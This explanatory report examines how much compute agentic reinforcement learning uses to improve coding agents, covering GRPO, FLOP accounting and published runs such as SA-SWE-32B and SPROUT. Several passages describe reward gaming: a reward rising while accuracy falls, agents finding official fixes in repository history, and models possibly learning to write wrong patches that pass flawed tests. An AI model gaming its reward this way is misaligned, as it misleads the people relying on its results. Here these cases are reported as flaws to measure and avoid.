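# How little compute reinforcement learning needs to make a language model a better agent

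## What is an agentic training run, and how is its compute counted?

A large language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) by repeatedly estimating which token should come next and picking one. Its choices depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools. It can then run commands on a computer, read the output, edit files, and search the web, over dozens of steps.

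Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in the better attempts more likely. When each attempt takes many steps and uses tools, this is called *agentic reinforcement learning*. Published runs on open models, whose weights anyone can download, show that some of this training takes little compute.

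The size of such a run matters for policy as well as for budgets. Some proposals for governing AI would permit AI tools but forbid general autonomous agents. An inspector enforcing such a rule might look for forbidden training in a developer's compute records, and could miss a small enough run. Whether a run is that small depends heavily on what one counts as part of it.

### From predicting text to acting

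Training happens in stages. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model a vast body of text and adjust its weights after each batch to improve its next-token predictions. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but isn't much use as an assistant. Next, in *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good written answers to example tasks. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. It requires a way to check the model's own answers, but no written examples. If a program can check them, for example by running a test suite, the score is a *verifiable reward*.

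Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence as the standard pipeline in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, and explain why reinforcement learning cannot replace the earlier stages. A model with random weights almost never produces a correct answer, so there is almost nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning therefore always starts from a pretrained model, and even a run that looks small depends on earlier training that used far more compute.

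In early reinforcement learning on language models, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat this as a degenerate case, a decision problem with a single step. Agentic episodes have more steps. The model sees only part of its surroundings at any moment, for example the files it has opened but not the rest of the repository. It can produce plain text or take actions, and the actions can change what it sees next. The training objective is the total reward over the whole episode. Often that reward arrives only at the end, so a model that fixes a bug after forty commands gets a single reward of 1, with no indication of which commands helped.

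### One training step, from start to finish

SA-SWE-32B is a good worked example because its developers published both the training method and the compute it used. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it from Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 33 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning on 4,500 software tasks. The model's score on a standard bug-fixing test rose from 24.4% to 39.4%.

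Each step of the run began with 64 tasks. A task consists of a code repository, a description of a problem in it, and tests that a correct repair will pass. The model made 8 separate attempts, or *rollouts*, at each task, for a total of 512 per step. In a rollout, the model reads the description, then issues commands one at a time and reads the output of each, until it submits a repair or hits a limit. The limits were 50 turns and a context of 32K tokens, where the context is everything the model has read and written so far in that attempt. The 8 rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A rollout scores 1 if its repair passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

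Next the software has to turn raw scores into a training signal, and the usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task. If a group has G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i, in the form that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give, is

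A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / (std(r₁ … r_G) + ε)

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model tries to fix one bug four times and only the first attempt passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If two of the four attempts had passed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a success on a task the model usually fails counts for more than a success on an easier one. If all four attempts fail, or all four pass, every advantage is zero, and the four rollouts use compute without contributing to the update. This happens often. In a run that *Divergent Paths* (2026) documents, each batch held 20 groups, and between 8 and 20 were left after the software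 dropped the groups with identical scores.

The step ends with the weight update. For every token the model wrote, the software divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated it. It multiplies this ratio by the rollout's advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the product. This makes tokens from successful rollouts more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely. GRPO also clips the ratio to a range around 1, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. Text from tools, such as the contents of a file, is part of the context, but the update does not train the model to produce it.

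Cao and colleagues trained SA-SWE-32B with a variant of GRPO. They compared each rollout's reward with the average of the *other* rollouts in its group and did not divide by the standard deviation. In the four-rollout example, this gives +1 for the success and −0.33 for each failure, which are GRPO's values on a different scale. The change probably matters little, because Khatri and colleagues tried three ways of normalizing advantages on an 8-billion-parameter model and got similar performance from all of them. Cao and colleagues also left rollouts that reached the turn or context limit out of the weight update. This matters more for the compute count, because the run used compute to generate rollouts that the model did not learn from directly.

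After the update, the new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins. Training SA-SWE-32B took 125 such steps.

### When a gain is meaningful

We call a gain in score after training *meaningful* if it is larger than the noise from random seeds and sampling, appears on tasks the model did not train on, and exceeds what better prompting or supervised training would give the same starting model.

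Noise can shift an agent's benchmark score by several percentage points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and changed nothing between runs. In one set-up, Qwen3-32B (the starting model of SA-SWE-32B) solved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across twelve combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the program that supplies a model with its prompts and tools), the gap between the worst and best runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Making the sampling as deterministic as possible did not help. Two rollouts that start out identical eventually differ in one token, which slightly changes the next command, and they diverge from there.

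The median standard deviation in these tests was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single evaluations has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Chance alone will produce a gap of four points or more roughly one time in twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point gain takes 36, while a 10-point gain may be clear from one.

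All of that concerns testing the same weights repeatedly. Training the model again from the same starting point, with a different random seed for the order of the data and similar choices, adds noise of its own. How much is less settled:

- *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points over three training seeds, for web-research agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model.
- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents directed the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and the worst was 6.9.
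- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variation between training runs at roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote. Those runs were supervised, so the figure carries over only loosely.

A gain of three or four points from one training run and one evaluation is therefore weak evidence, but a gain of fifteen points is hard to explain as luck.

The test tasks must be held out of training because a rising training score can mean that the model has memorized its tasks or found a way to raise its score without doing them properly. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few chips, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Small test sets are also unreliable. Verma's ranking of several models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

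The comparison with prompting and supervised training is the easiest to skip, because a before-and-after score looks complete without it. An agent's score can change a lot without any training. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues in one scaffold and 34.9% in another. DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, went from 20.4% to 31.4% when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If the "before" score comes from a poor set-up and the "after" score from a good one, the set-up may account for the whole gain. Similarly, if supervised training on a few thousand example transcripts would have improved the starting model just as much, the result doesn't show a special benefit from reinforcement learning.

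### The units: FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training runs involve so many that people write the total as a power of ten.

A language model's training compute can be estimated from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a *forward pass* takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on that token also requires a *backward pass*, which computes how each parameter should change and uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds these to get 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning has to generate the tokens before it can train on them, which adds another forward pass. Shen and colleagues therefore count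 8 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 for generation and 6 for training.

A *GPU-hour* is one AI chip in use for one hour. Developers pay for GPU-hours and data centers can log them, but how much computation a GPU-hour provides depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100 can do at most 989 × 10^12 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak of 2,250 × 10^12 for the newer B300, so a B300 can do up to 2.3 times as much arithmetic in an hour.

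*Utilization*, which engineers call model FLOPs utilization (MFU), connects the two units. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job uses. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40% in training, but real jobs often fall short. For example, the Beam developers reached a steady 21% in pretraining.

"Utilization" also has a looser meaning, the share of time in which a chip is busy with any task. Cao and colleagues use it this way when they report that GPU utilization stayed at around 90% while their model generated rollouts. So does *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which reports an average of 93.2% for one training framework and 45.2% for another. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still do very little arithmetic, because it spends most of that time fetching numbers from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that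 when memory is the bottleneck, the busy-time measure can stay high while MFU drops.

### One run, counted twice

There are two ways to estimate how much computing SA-SWE-32B took. One starts from the hardware. Cao and colleagues put the cost at 4,601 H100-hours. (On 16 H100s, the set-up they describe, that is about twelve days, or a little over two hours per training step.) Multiply by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's peak rate:

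4,601 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Call this the *chip-time ceiling*. The chips could not have done more arithmetic than this at that precision, and they certainly did less.

The other way starts from the recipe. With 125 steps, 64 tasks and 8 rollouts per task, the model made 64,000 attempts. If every attempt had used its full 32K tokens, the total would be about 2.1 billion tokens. At 33 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token:

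2.1 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP

We call this the *recipe count*. It is too high in one respect, because many rollouts will have finished before they reached the limit, but it also leaves out some things discussed below.

The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models sets out both ways of estimating training compute, one based on hardware and the other on architecture. Developers must record how they made their estimate, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The permitted error is 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

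The two figures for SA-SWE-32B differ by a factor of about thirty, so if the recipe count were complete, the run would have used 3.4% of the compute its chips could deliver.

### Where the factor of thirty comes from

Chips sit idle for part of an agentic training run. In the simplest arrangement, all chips generate rollouts and wait for the last one to finish before starting the weight update. Agent rollouts vary widely in length, so the wait can be long. *Heddle* (2026) profiles a coding workload in which the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median one. *ROSE* (2026) attributes over 70% of total training time to generating rollouts. Environment delays also leave chips with little to do. In the runs behind *RollArt* (2025), resetting environments took up 78% of the rollout time when some of them timed out.

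In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in four set-ups on mathematics and database tasks. Waiting for the last rollouts took up between 12.7% and 30% of all GPU-hours, and generating those last few in small, inefficient batches took up another 2.5% to 9.8%. Even in the worst case, the chips achieved 57% of the best throughput available, so these losses explain a factor of less than two. The idle share during generation was probably even smaller for SA-SWE-32B. Cao and colleagues built their system to generate text while environments were being prepared, which is slow, and their 90% busy time suggests that this worked.

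Slow generation likely accounts for more. The "best throughput available" in the measurements by Jacob and colleagues is far below the chip's arithmetic peak whenever the model is generating text. To produce one token, the chip must load every weight from memory, about 66 gigabytes for a 33-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and it then does only two operations with each weight. Generating many rollouts at once spreads the loading over more tokens, which raises utilization greatly but still leaves it well below the peak. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that, on a single H100, one model used 0.1% of the chip's peak when it generated the ordinary way and just under 10% with good batching, while a smaller model reached only 3.3% even with batching. These are small audio models, so the exact numbers will not transfer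 to a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. But a training run that spends most of its time generating will still have low average utilization, however high its utilization is during the weight updates.

The remaining causes work from the other side. They are arithmetic that the chips really did and the recipe count omits.

Some of it is repeated passes over the same tokens. Many GRPO runs keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and penalize the trained model for drifting away from it, which takes one more forward pass per token. Many also recompute the probabilities of the generated tokens before the update, which takes another. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) reaches 10 FLOP per parameter per token with the recomputation and no reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reaches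 10 with a reference model and no recomputation, and 12 with both. SA-SWE-32B had no drift penalty and so no need for a reference model, which makes 8 or 10 the right figure for it. Applied to the same recipe, the conventions give:

| What the count includes | FLOP per parameter per token | Total for SA-SWE-32B's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 6 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Generation and updates | 8 | 5.5 × 10^20 |
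| One extra forward pass | 10 | 6.9 × 10^20 |
| Two extra forward passes | 12 | 8.3 × 10^20 |
| Chip time at peak rate | does not apply | 1.6 × 10^22 |

To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. None of these conventions counts this repeated work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job in which counting it raised the reported utilization from 26% to 33%, close to the 34% that the chips' own counters showed.

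Training an agent involves a repetition that single-reply training lacks, and it can be much larger than the other repetitions. Each time a tool returns its output, the model must process the conversation again before it writes the next command. A server can avoid most of this reprocessing by storing earlier intermediate results, but it does not always do so. In *Divergent Paths*, 16,000 rollouts on an 8-billion-parameter model processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation, including every prompt, while the weight updates covered only 0.108 billion. That is about 156,000 processed tokens per rollout, while the transcripts that reached the update averaged somewhere between 7,000 and 17,000 tokens. Generation accounted for 89% of the run's 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

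SA-SWE-32B's rollouts averaged 25 turns late in training. If the text grew evenly over those turns and the server stored nothing between them, the model would have read each token about 13 times on average. By this rough estimate, the recipe count would rise fourfold, to about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the implied utilization would rise from 3.4% to about 13%. The recipe count is therefore an upper bound only if the system processes each token once in generation and once in training.

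The shortcut of 2 or 6 FLOP per parameter also omits the cost of *attention*, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. This cost grows with the length of the text. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives the fuller formula for training: 6 per parameter, plus 12 × L × H × Q × S, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each, Q the width of a head and S the length of the sequence. In ordinary pretraining the second term can be negligible; the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts it at about 2%. Long agent transcripts are another matter. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128. At a length of 32K tokens the attention term comes to about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, slightly more than the 2.0 × 10^11 from the parameters. For rollouts that fill the context, then, the simple count may be too low by half. (The formula is somewhat generous,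 since a token attends only to earlier tokens. A stricter version would halve the addition.)

We can't reliably estimate how much each of these causes contributes to the factor of thirty in this run. But the true amount of arithmetic lies between the two figures, probably in the lower part of the range.

### Why a compute figure needs a label

The two counts suit different purposes. An inspector who knows only how many chips a developer had, and for how long, can calculate the chip-time ceiling. Someone estimating how much learning a compute budget allows, or comparing a run with a limit stated in FLOP, needs something closer to the recipe count. Comparing one run's recipe count with another's chip-time ceiling is misleading, because a run that appears to use a thirtieth of the compute of SA-SWE-32B may use just as much.

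Published utilization figures do not make conversion straightforward, because they also depend on choices about what to count. *ThunderSync* (2026), for example, defines utilization only for the chips that update the weights. Time these chips spend waiting for rollouts lowers the figure, and the arithmetic used to generate the rollouts is not counted. Multiplying such a percentage by a run's total GPU-hours would give a number with no clear meaning.

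Even papers that plot performance against FLOP may count different parts of the training run. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token and leaves out generation. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of small planning agents, also counts only the weight updates and leaves counting the rollouts to future work. This convention misses about a quarter of the simplest full count for single replies, but it would miss nearly nine tenths for an agent that re-reads its context at every turn, as in the *Divergent Paths* run.

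## How much have small runs improved coding agents?

Coding suits small agentic runs because a software project's own tests can serve as the verifiable reward. In 2025, runs of roughly 4,600 to 9,200 H100-hours raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from about 24% to about 40% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In 2026, runs of about a tenth that size raised a newer 9-billion-parameter model's score from 57% to 63%. Both gains are well beyond what noise would explain. Improvement on other kinds of task is much less certain, and in one 2026 experiment the trained model scored below its starting model on two of three tests.

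### Three runs from one starting model

Three groups trained Qwen3-32B on almost the same tasks, about 4,500 software problems from the R2E-Gym collection. Together, their runs come close to a replication, though no group set out to repeat another's run exactly.

The earliest run produced a model called DeepSWE. (A 2026 coding benchmark has the same name, and this report calls it "the DeepSWE benchmark".) Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes 200 training steps over six days on 64 H100s. Each step used 64 tasks with 8 attempts at each, for a total of about 102,000 attempts. The developers removed any training task from a repository that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 evaluations. Cao and colleagues say the run used 9,180 H100-hours, which is consistent with 64 chips running for six days.

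SA-SWE-32B, the worked example of the previous section, went from 24.4% to 39.4% using 4,601 H100-hours, half as many as DeepSWE. Most of the saving came from needing 125 steps instead of 200, and the rest from using about 37 H100-hours per step instead of 46. Cao and colleagues credit the faster learning mainly to a better search tool, which finds code by its structure. With only a command line, the model failed as many as 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch, which left it few to learn from. The training software also gave the model hints, for example when a command failed or when it was about to run out of turns. The trained model did about as well on the final test without the search tool, so the gain doesn't depend on having it.

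Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND BINARY VERIFIABLE REWARDS*, trained Qwen3-32B for 270 steps on 128 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. A run took six to eight days, or 18,400 to 24,600 A100-hours. With test results as the only reward, the model reached 34.4%. They used the same recipe to train the smaller Qwen3-14B on 64 A100s for six to eight days, or 9,200 to 12,300 A100-hours. That model reached 31.0% after 270 steps and 32.1% after 400.

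The three runs on Qwen3-32B ended at 34.4%, 39.4% and 42.2%. These scores don't reliably rank the models, because each group tested its model in a different scaffold. DeepSWE's score fell from 42.2% to 36.4% when Cao and colleagues tested it in their own simple scaffold. SA-SWE-32B leads it by three points in that scaffold, a gap that two evaluations of the same model could produce by chance. Together, the runs show that this recipe adds roughly 10 to 19 points to Qwen3-32B. Three groups have now found gains of this size, which are too large to be sampling noise.

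At best, reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-32B slightly more than supervised training did. Together AI also trained the model to imitate transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The resulting models scored slightly below SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from 5,016 Claude transcripts and scores 40.2%. Reinforcement learning took the same starting model to 42.2%. The practical difference is that imitation needs a stronger model to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only tasks with tests.

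The 9,180 H100-hours also cover only the run that worked. Together AI lists several that didn't. Reinforcement learning didn't improve any of four imitation-trained models after 100 iterations each. Runs on two other task collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, brought little improvement, often because no rollout in a group succeeded. Training Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step "thinking" switched off also brought little. If each iteration took as much compute as in the final run, the four runs on imitation-trained models alone used about 18,000 H100-hours, twice as many as the successful run. Developers need this extra compute only if they have to find a new recipe rather than copy a published one.

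### Getting more from failed attempts

Wu and colleagues tested an addition to the usual reward, which they call behavioral self-rewarding. GRPO provides no training signal on a task whose rollouts all fail, even if one came close and another never found the right file. In their method, the model itself compares pairs of failed rollouts, with the official fix in view, and judges which shows better debugging. The software turns these judgments into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed rollout never scores as high as a successful one.

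On SWE-bench Verified, the addition raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.2 points after 270 steps and 2.6 points after 400 steps, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 1.1 points. It lengthened training of the smaller model by about 20%. Random bonuses of the same size didn't raise the score (30.9%, against 31.0% without them), which suggests that the judgments carry some information. But the error bars come from evaluating each trained model three times and don't include the variation between training runs, and gains of one to three points are within that variation. Every comparison favored the method, including on two other benchmarks, but these are repeated tests of the same few trained models, so they are weaker evidence than tests of separately trained models would be.

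### Does training on bug fixes help elsewhere?

SA-SWE-32B was trained only on software repair. Cao and colleagues also tested it on Terminal-Bench (work at a command line), BrowseComp-Plus (answering questions by searching a fixed collection of documents) and WebArena (tasks on working copies of websites). It did slightly better than its starting model on all three.

These gains are smaller than their sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two scores, add the two terms before taking the root. On Terminal-Bench that gives

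√(0.1375 × 0.8625 / 80 + 0.1625 × 0.8375 / 80) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points, for a gain of 2.5 points that consists of two extra tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 24.4% | 39.4% | 15.0 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 80 | 13.75% | 16.25% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 18.1% | 19.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| WebArena | 812 | 15.8% | 17.0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |

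Pooling the three outside tests gives a gain of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.3. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be somewhat more precise. The scores are consistent with no transfer, but they rule out a gain close to the 15 points on software repair.

Outside coding, training seems to have changed the model's behavior more than its success rate. During training, its average number of searches per attempt rose from three to four and its average number of turns from 18 to 25. On BrowseComp-Plus, which doesn't involve code, the trained model also took more turns than its starting model, 4.6 on average instead of 3.7, but this barely helped it find the answer.

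### Separating reinforcement learning from the training before it

Some of the largest published gains came from training that included a supervised stage. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, from 11.4% to 39.0%. The paper gives scores for each stage, so readers can see how much reinforcement learning contributed.

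The developers began with *rejection fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate its own successes. The model attempted each of 7,249 tasks ten times, and the developers trained it on the 6,548 transcripts that passed the tests. This mainly taught the model to format its commands correctly, since badly formatted commands had been the main cause of its low score. Reinforcement learning followed in two stages, with a context of 65K tokens in the first and 131K in the second. The developers kept the May and June editions of SWE-rebench, a monthly collection of software tasks, out of training so that they could test the model on new tasks.

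| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, 65K context | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, 131K context | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, rejection fine-tuning added 9.1 points and reinforcement learning added 18.5. On the two sets of fresh tasks, reinforcement learning added 12.5 and 10.7 points, which is less but still far more than the standard errors of one to two points. The benefit of the second stage of reinforcement learning is doubtful. It added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and essentially nothing on the fresh tasks. Some of the 3.3 points may come from the test conditions, because Golubev and colleagues tested the final model with the longer context and the earlier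 ones with the shorter.

The run by Golubev and colleagues was probably not small. It used 128 H200 chips and more than 100 iterations, each with 1,000 to 3,000 rollouts. That makes at least 100,000 rollouts, compared with 64,000 for SA-SWE-32B. The model was also more than twice the size of SA-SWE-32B and used two to four times the context. Golubev and colleagues don't say how long the run took, so the total GPU-hours are unknown.

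The Nebius experience also contradicts part of the DeepSWE recipe. Together AI found that training went better when the software ignored rollouts that ran out of turns, time or context. Golubev and colleagues advise caution, because in many of these rollouts from their runs, the model was stuck in a loop. If the software ignores them, it never penalizes the looping, which can then become more common.

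In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, most of the gain came from imitation. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scores below 10% on SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate about 12,600 successful transcripts from two stronger open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, raised its score to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 3.6 points of a total gain of more than 50, and a difference that small could be evaluation noise.

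The *SWE-Master* result fits with Together AI's failure to improve its imitation-trained models. Once a model has learned from many good transcripts, a modest reinforcement-learning run may add little. Golubev and colleagues got much more from reinforcement learning, but they had first fine-tuned their model only on its own successes, and it scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning began.

### The smallest run with a solid result

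The strongest evidence about very small runs comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a single server with eight AMD MI355X chips. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, for a total of 10,240 rollouts. A run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, which is roughly one to two days on that server. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which almost no one else in this field does.

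Researchers examined whether errors in the training tasks matter, using SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from GitHub in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI systems audited the tests, and the researchers counted a suspected error only if the tests actually rejected a reasonable alternative fix. Of about 2,000 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct solutions. For example, one task required a warning that a feature was going out of use but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test accepted only the original programmer's exact sentence, so training on this task rewards the model for guessing that sentence.

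Zhang and colleagues then compared training sets of 512 tasks each. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty. For a third set, they replaced the original tasks that the model never solved, which is a common, low-effort way to clean up a collection. For a fourth, they added stricter tests to the audited tasks. They scored every model on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that differs from the training tasks in programming languages, scaffold and how long attempts can be. Neither benchmark shares a repository with the training set.

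| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with stricter tests | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds. With audited tasks, the model gained 5.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Averaged over the two benchmarks, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. The gain is modest but larger than the variation between seeds, and it appears on unfamiliar code in an unfamiliar set-up.

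With the original tasks, the model gained 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on SWE-bench Pro. Testing only on SWE-bench Verified would have made the training look like a small success. Removing the tasks the model never solved did no better overall, because those tasks hardly affect training. Most of the harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves.

Longer training on the original tasks made the results worse. On 100 separate tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the best version of each model, scores peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. Runs on the audited tasks had reached 53.0% by then. A developer with poor tasks would therefore have got the best result with well under half the compute, while one with good tasks would have needed nearly all of it. The GPU-hours don't include the work of checking the tasks.

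### When ordinary training lowers the score

A small run can also fail to improve a strong model, or make it worse. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 software tasks using eight Nvidia B300 chips, with 256 rollouts per step and a context of up to 128K tokens. They compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, SPROUT.

In ordinary GRPO the model makes eight attempts at each task from the beginning. With SPROUT it makes two attempts from the beginning, and the software saves the state of the disk and the conversation after every turn. Six more attempts then continue from one of these saved points. If both initial attempts failed, the model reads the test results, picks a turn from which the attempt could be rescued, writes a corrected turn and continues from there. During the weight update the software hides the test results, so the model learns to make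 the correction without them. Because the later attempts reuse earlier work, a training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77.

| Test | Tasks | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO improved the model's score on the test most similar to the training tasks, but the model finished below its starting score on the other two. The test sets are small, and chance could explain both drops. The model solved four fewer tasks on DeepSWE, about half a standard error, and nine fewer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a drop of 10.1 points with a standard error of 7.4. These results give little evidence that training made the model a better agent in general, and the runs on unaudited SWE-Gym tasks didn't show a general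 improvement either.

SPROUT did better, gaining 21.6 points (standard error 8.5) on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard and 14.6 points (standard error 7.3) on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The two methods differ by 22 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is very unlikely to be sampling error. Luck in training could still explain part of the gap, because Liu and colleagues give one score per method and test, with no spread over seeds. The experiment suggests that the choice of training method can decide whether a small run helps at all.

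Liu and colleagues report that each step takes about 30 B300-hours with ordinary GRPO and 18 with SPROUT. One pass through their 2,115 tasks would take 66 steps, or roughly 2,000 B300-hours with GRPO and 1,200 with SPROUT.

### Why SWE-bench Verified is a weak yardstick

Nearly all the gains from 2025 were measured on SWE-bench Verified, and confidence in that benchmark has fallen since. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set by having people screen the tasks, announced that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability. Zhang and colleagues summarize the case against it. OpenAI audited tasks that models often fail and found that most had tests that reject valid solutions. The tests also accept some wrong solutions, and when other researchers strengthened them, a fifth of the patches that had passed turned out to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had to drop two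 tasks from their own evaluation because a patch that changed nothing passed the tests.

Another problem is that the issues and their fixes have been public for years. OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark was that models had seen some of the problems in training. Agents can also sometimes look up the answer. Song and colleagues disabled two commands that show a repository's history so their agent could not find the official fix there.

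It is hard to tell how much exposure inflates the scores in these runs. The 14-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained for 400 steps solved 32.1% of SWE-bench Verified but only 6.3% of SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of 300 more recent issues. Some of that gap may be because the recent issues are harder. The Nebius starting model did better on fresh issues, solving 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified and over 14% of each fresh edition of SWE-rebench.

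The benchmark is also narrow. Golubev and colleagues drew 50 of its tasks at random for quick checks during training, and 24 of them come from a single project, the web framework Django. Wu and colleagues also ran SWE-bench Verified periodically during training. Another weakness is that developers who see the test score during training can stop at a good moment or change the recipe in response, which makes the final score somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using 100 tasks to choose their models and reporting scores on the rest.

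Faulty tests affect the score both before and after training, so they don't erase a gain of 15 points. If a fifth of all passing patches are wrong in both cases, SA-SWE-32B's gain in genuine fixes is 12 points instead of 15. It would be a bigger problem if reinforcement learning taught models to produce wrong patches that pass, which could happen because its reward has the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on the training tasks to which they had added stricter tests. Those tests rejected about 19% of the model's passing patches, and the share stayed about the same throughout the 80 steps of training.

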